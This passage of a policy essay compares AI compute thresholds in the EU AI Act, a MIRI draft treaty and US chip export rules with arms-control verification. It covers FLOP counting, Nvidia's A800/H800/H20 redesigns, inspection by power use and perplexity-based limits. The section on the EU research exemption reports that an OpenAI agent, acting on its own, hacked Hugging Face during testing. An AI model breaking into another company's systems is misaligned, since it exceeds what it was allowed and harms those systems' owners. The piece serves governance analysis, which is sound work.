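It is less clear how to count branches. Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then uses another 10^24 to make each of three specialised versions, including one for medicine and one for programmers. Each version took 9 × 10^24 FLOP including pre-training, but the whole family took 1.1 × 10^25. One could argue for adding all the compute together, since the Commission regards the versions as one model, or for counting each version separately, since the compute used to specialise the medical version contributed nothing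 to the one for programmers. The second reading fits the general rule better, but a rival government would have an obvious interest in the first.

When another company modifies the model, the Commission's rule of thumb is that the modifier becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original took 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a modifier could add 3 × 10^24 and stay below a third. The modified model would have taken 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP in total, yet neither company would have crossed a threshold under these criteria. The Commission could still designate such a model because of its capabilities.

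The modifier may not know how much compute the original took, just as American analysts did not know the weight of the SS-13 when they had to judge the SS-25 against it. Unlike the SALT II negotiators, the Commission specified what to do when the baseline is missing. If the original is not in the high-risk class, the modifier uses a third of the 10^23 at which a model normally counts as general-purpose. In the example, not knowing the original's compute reduces the permitted modification from about 3.2 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22, roughly a hundredfold.

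The MIRI draft has a similar problem. It bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Its drafters explain that they mean this for models created before the agreement takes effect, since many people already have copies of them, but a party that read only the ban itself might apply it to new models too. A developer that pre-trained a new model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP and post-trained it with 2 × 10^23 FLOP would comply under the drafters' reading but be in breach under the broader one. Such an explanation protects the developer only if the parties adopt it as part of the agreement.

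### The EU's research exemption

The definition of a model also affects whether the AI Act covers testing inside a company. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model acting on its own, hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stan (2026) reported the incident in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. These powers allowed it to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models, and that some lawyers thought the law did not cover such testing.

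Their argument starts from the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". If an unreleased model is not a general-purpose model, its developer has no duties towards the Commission. Article 2 separately excludes research, testing and development before release.

The opposing argument is that the law applies before a model is released. The Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before pre-training begins, notify the Commission in advance if they expect to pass the threshold, and manage risks throughout development. Those duties would make little sense if the law applied only after release. The two positions can be partly reconciled, because a company that plans to sell a model in Europe can have duties during its development while a company that never releases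 its model has none. But a company can change its plans, and a model kept for internal use may be the most capable one it has.

Whether the test involved a new model also matters. If the agent ran on an updated version of a model already on the market, the Commission would regard it as the same model, and the exemption would be hard to invoke. If it came from a new pre-training run, the lawyers' case would be stronger. Article 2 also withholds the exemption from testing "in real world conditions". The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and nobody had planned for the agent to break into another company's computers.

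Like the ABM Treaty's exemption for space-tracking radars, this exemption is weak because it depends on a purpose outsiders cannot see. A company that uses an unreleased model to write most of its software could call that development. The Court of Justice of the European Union can decide what this exemption means, whereas no court could do so for the treaty. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, so both readings remain arguable until the court rules.

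### Precision, clusters and chips

Chips can calculate with long, precise numbers or short, rough ones. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and developers increasingly train with the shorter numbers. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. American export rules multiply a chip's speed by the length of the numbers, so an H100 gets almost the same score at either length (989 × 16 ≈ 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800, with speeds in trillions of operations per second). Both methods are reasonable, but a treaty that did not choose between them would invite a dispute over a factor of two.

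The term "floating-point" can also leave some computation uncounted. It describes numbers with a movable decimal point, but chips can calculate with whole numbers too. The American order of 2023 covered "integer or floating-point operations", while the AI Act mentions only floating-point operations. Under the AI Act's wording, a developer that trained a model entirely with whole numbers could claim to have used no FLOP at all, though few developers could do this today at the largest scale.

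The same American order required companies to report any computing cluster that was in a single data centre, had internal links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a "theoretical maximum" capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that capacity takes about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, about 51,000 at 8-bit, or about 25,000 at 8-bit using the advertised speed for calculations that skip zeros. The order did not specify which measure to use, although "theoretical maximum" favours the one that needs the fewest chips. A company with two buildings a kilometre apart could also argue that it had two data centres.

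The MIRI draft would cover clusters with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, and treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, share fast links or work together. This definition resolves the case of the two buildings but creates another problem, because twenty firms that each rent space for one chip in the same building might count as joint owners of a cluster.

An estimate of training computation also depends on which parameters are counted. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 6ND formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if N includes only the parameters used for each token, and 6 × 10^25 if it includes all of them. Only the first figure describes the work the chips did, and the Commission recommends the formula only for dense models, which V3 is not. An outside analyst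 who knew the model's size but not its design could overestimate the computation by a factor of 18 and believe the developer had hidden a huge training run.

### The A800 and H800

DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a chip Nvidia made because of a US export threshold. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China advanced AI chips that scored at least 4,800 on the speed-times-length measure and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within weeks the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was a similarly modified version of the H100.

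| Chip | Score | Link speed (GB/s) | Licence needed in October 2022 | Licence needed under the October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet on sale | No |

Nvidia said publicly that the A800 met the government's test and that customers could not reprogram it to exceed the limit. Selling the chips without a licence did not violate the rule, which required one only for chips that met both conditions, and these met one. Critics called the chips evasion, and circumvention is a fair description if the rule's purpose was to keep China from training advanced models. Slower links make it harder to train a model across thousands of chips, but engineers can reorganise the work to exchange less data, as DeepSeek did with 2,048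 H800s.

But the Commerce Department had written the link speed into the rule, which at least implied that chips with slower links were acceptable. It could fix the problem without proving bad faith, and in October 2023 it dropped the link speed and added a measure of performance per square millimetre of chip. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which one of the new limits began. In December 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if companies redesigned a chip around a particular line to enable AI, she would control it the next day.

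The H20 calculated slowly but had very fast memory, which suits running a finished model. In April 2025 Washington told Nvidia it needed a licence for that chip too, then began granting licences a few months later. In January 2026 it agreed to consider sales of some much faster chips, including the H200, case by case. In little more than three years, the department had repeatedly changed which chips it would allow. Some changes corrected a technical definition, and others reflected a different policy towards China. If a treaty partner changed its position this often, the other side might mistake a change of policy for bad faith.

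### Power use and missing chips

Inspectors monitoring a compute limit would rarely see a training run directly. They might see a data centre's electricity use, its cooling equipment or a list of its chips. The 16,000 H100s in the earlier example would draw about 22 megawatts, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of server and cooling power. If a site that had declared no training drew that much for 23 days, inspectors would have reason to ask questions.

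The site might also be answering millions of users' requests, running weather simulations for another customer or testing newly installed servers. Cooling takes more power in a heatwave. Training often makes power use rise and fall regularly, because thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results. This pattern is better evidence of training than total power use, but some scientific simulations produce a similar one, and operators smooth out the swings to protect the electricity grid.

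Missing chips also have ordinary explanations. Operators return faulty chips to the manufacturer, keep spares in warehouses, and buy chips before they have the power to run them. A clerk may record a serial number wrongly, or a company may sell old servers without telling the right office. An error of 2 per cent in an inventory of 100,000 chips leaves 2,000 unaccounted for.

That many H100s at 40 per cent utilisation could perform 10^24 operations in about 15 days, enough to reach the limit in the MIRI draft. A small bookkeeping error can therefore involve as many chips as a serious violation. Inspectors cannot assume that a discrepancy is innocent, because chips do get smuggled. In December 2025 American prosecutors said they had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Inspectors could usually tell a broken chip from a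 stolen one by checking serial numbers against repair records and visiting the warehouse.

A model that performs much better than its declared compute suggests could also arouse suspicion. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that outsiders generally overestimated the compute behind the company's Claude models, and that most of those released that year, including some at the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP. backslashN pointed out in an online discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), that this figure includes post-training.

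An inspector who estimated Anthropic's training compute from Claude's abilities, using a formula based on less efficient developers, would have concluded that Anthropic was hiding training runs. American analysts made much the same mistake when they applied the Nevada formula to Kazakhstan. BackslashN drew a more worrying conclusion, that if frontier models need so little compute, clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be able to train dangerous ones.

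### Perplexity as a substitute

If the same compute produces ever better models, a limit might work better if it measured the models instead. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure of how well a pre-trained model predicts text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between:

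log-perplexity = average of −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model always gives the right token a probability of one half, the log-perplexity is 0.69 and the perplexity is 2. A lower figure means better prediction. Researchers also call log-perplexity pre-training loss.

Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, according to a passage reproduced in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). He proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A week later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders argued more broadly for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative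 to people.

OpenAI also published the figures for 13 of its models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. Compute thresholds might have missed much of this acceleration if it came from better methods.

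A limit based on perplexity would also have undefined terms. OpenAI measured perplexity on a small sample of its own unpublished code, and other companies have different code. Davidmanheim objected that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a passage, with a total of 1,040 units of −ln(p). If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.65, and only the second model crosses a limit of 0.70. Developers could remove this difference by averaging over characters instead of tokens, but they would still need to agree on the text.

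The reply from Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, came on 4 December. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists them. Loss does not register gains from reinforcement learning, a developer can change the figure by adjusting the training data or the format of the test, and a cap would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on a general index of capability:

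| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan's first objection is therefore right, at least for these models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, made the same criticism but still thought the measure highly useful, mainly for tracking one developer's progress.

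In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much a cap on computing power would slow AI progress. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best ones overall. If the result also holds for the leading companies' models, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure that it does, especially because a cap would give developers a new reason to focus on post-training.

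Anthropic would rather combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear, but much harder to define. Two companies might agree on a test of general capability and still argue about how long the model may think, which tools it may use and how many attempts it gets. Pachocki had not proposed using perplexity alone either, so his position is closer to Anthropic's than the exchange might suggest.

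### Whether a technical body can keep definitions current

Opponents of precise definitions can point to the H20 and to the EU's threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would pass 10^25 within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but it had not committed to this. McCandlish wanted regulators elsewhere to lower their threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 because the higher figure missed capable models. Both complaints are reasonable, since the same number can cover too many ordinary models and, because methods improve, miss new ones that matter.

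A vague standard such as "the most advanced models" would not go out of date and would be harder to design around. But nobody could know in advance whether they had to comply, and each government would judge the other's models by its own interpretation of the standard, as the United States did with Soviet encryption.

The usual answer to undefined terms is to define them precisely and let a technical body revise the definitions. The Commission can already change the EU's threshold without a new law, and the MIRI draft would give its own technical body a similar power. Consultation can also catch mistakes early. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* reports that the Commission raised the level for a general-purpose model from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP between its draft and final guidelines, after finding that the lower figure rested partly on academic research models.

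This works well when one authority makes the rules. Between rival states, the body would need either unanimous consent or a vote to change a definition. If consent had to be unanimous, a government that benefited from an outdated definition could block the change. But a government might not join a body that could outvote it on limits to a technology it considers vital. As a compromise, technical experts could vote on counting methods, such as how to treat recomputed activations, while governments set the size of the limit. The experts would also need a rule for runs already under way, so that a change did not turn a legal run into a violation.

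Drafters could also use counting rules like START's, which accept some inaccuracy. They might assume that every chip in a declared training cluster ran at full speed for as long as it was assigned to the run. The example would then count as 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 9.6 × 10^24, and the parties would set the limit higher to allow for it. Inspectors would only have to count chips and days, and the parties would not have to argue about activations. However, developers who used their chips efficiently would gain an advantage.

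### Where the comparison with arms control fails

Most existing compute thresholds bind companies under domestic or European law. A regulator can demand their records and fine them, and a court can decide what a term means. The SCC had none of these powers. Crossing 10^25 FLOP does not breach the AI Act but creates duties, and a provider may argue that they should not apply to its model. In the counting example, the provider would risk a late notification and perhaps a fine. Under a treaty like the MIRI draft, the same disagreement could lead to an accusation that a state had broken a ban.

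A missile stays in its silo, where satellites can count it for years, but a training run ends after a few weeks and leaves behind a file that anyone with access can copy. The chips then go on to other, mostly commercial work. A state could therefore comply with a limit on new training while copies of an illegal model spread, and inspectors who found such a model might not be able to tell when or where it was trained.

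Compute should be easier to verify than throw-weight in one respect, because a developer's logs can record almost exactly which chips ran, for how long and on which tasks. American analysts had to reconstruct a missile's weight from noisy radio signals, but an inspector could read the logs if the developer granted access and could show that the logs were complete. Companies guard these logs as trade secrets, and McCandlish admitted that publishing even a rough figure put a company at some competitive disadvantage. Governments that use AI for military purposes would probably guard their logs even more closely.

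The most important difference between explosive yield and compute is that compute is only a proxy for the capabilities people fear. A 150-kiloton explosion was as powerful in 1990 as in 1974, so a correct measurement of yield had the same military significance in both years. But the capability a developer can get from 10^25 FLOP grows as methods improve. Two governments could agree on every term in a compute limit, count perfectly and comply fully, and each could still have a model the limit was supposed to prevent within a few years.
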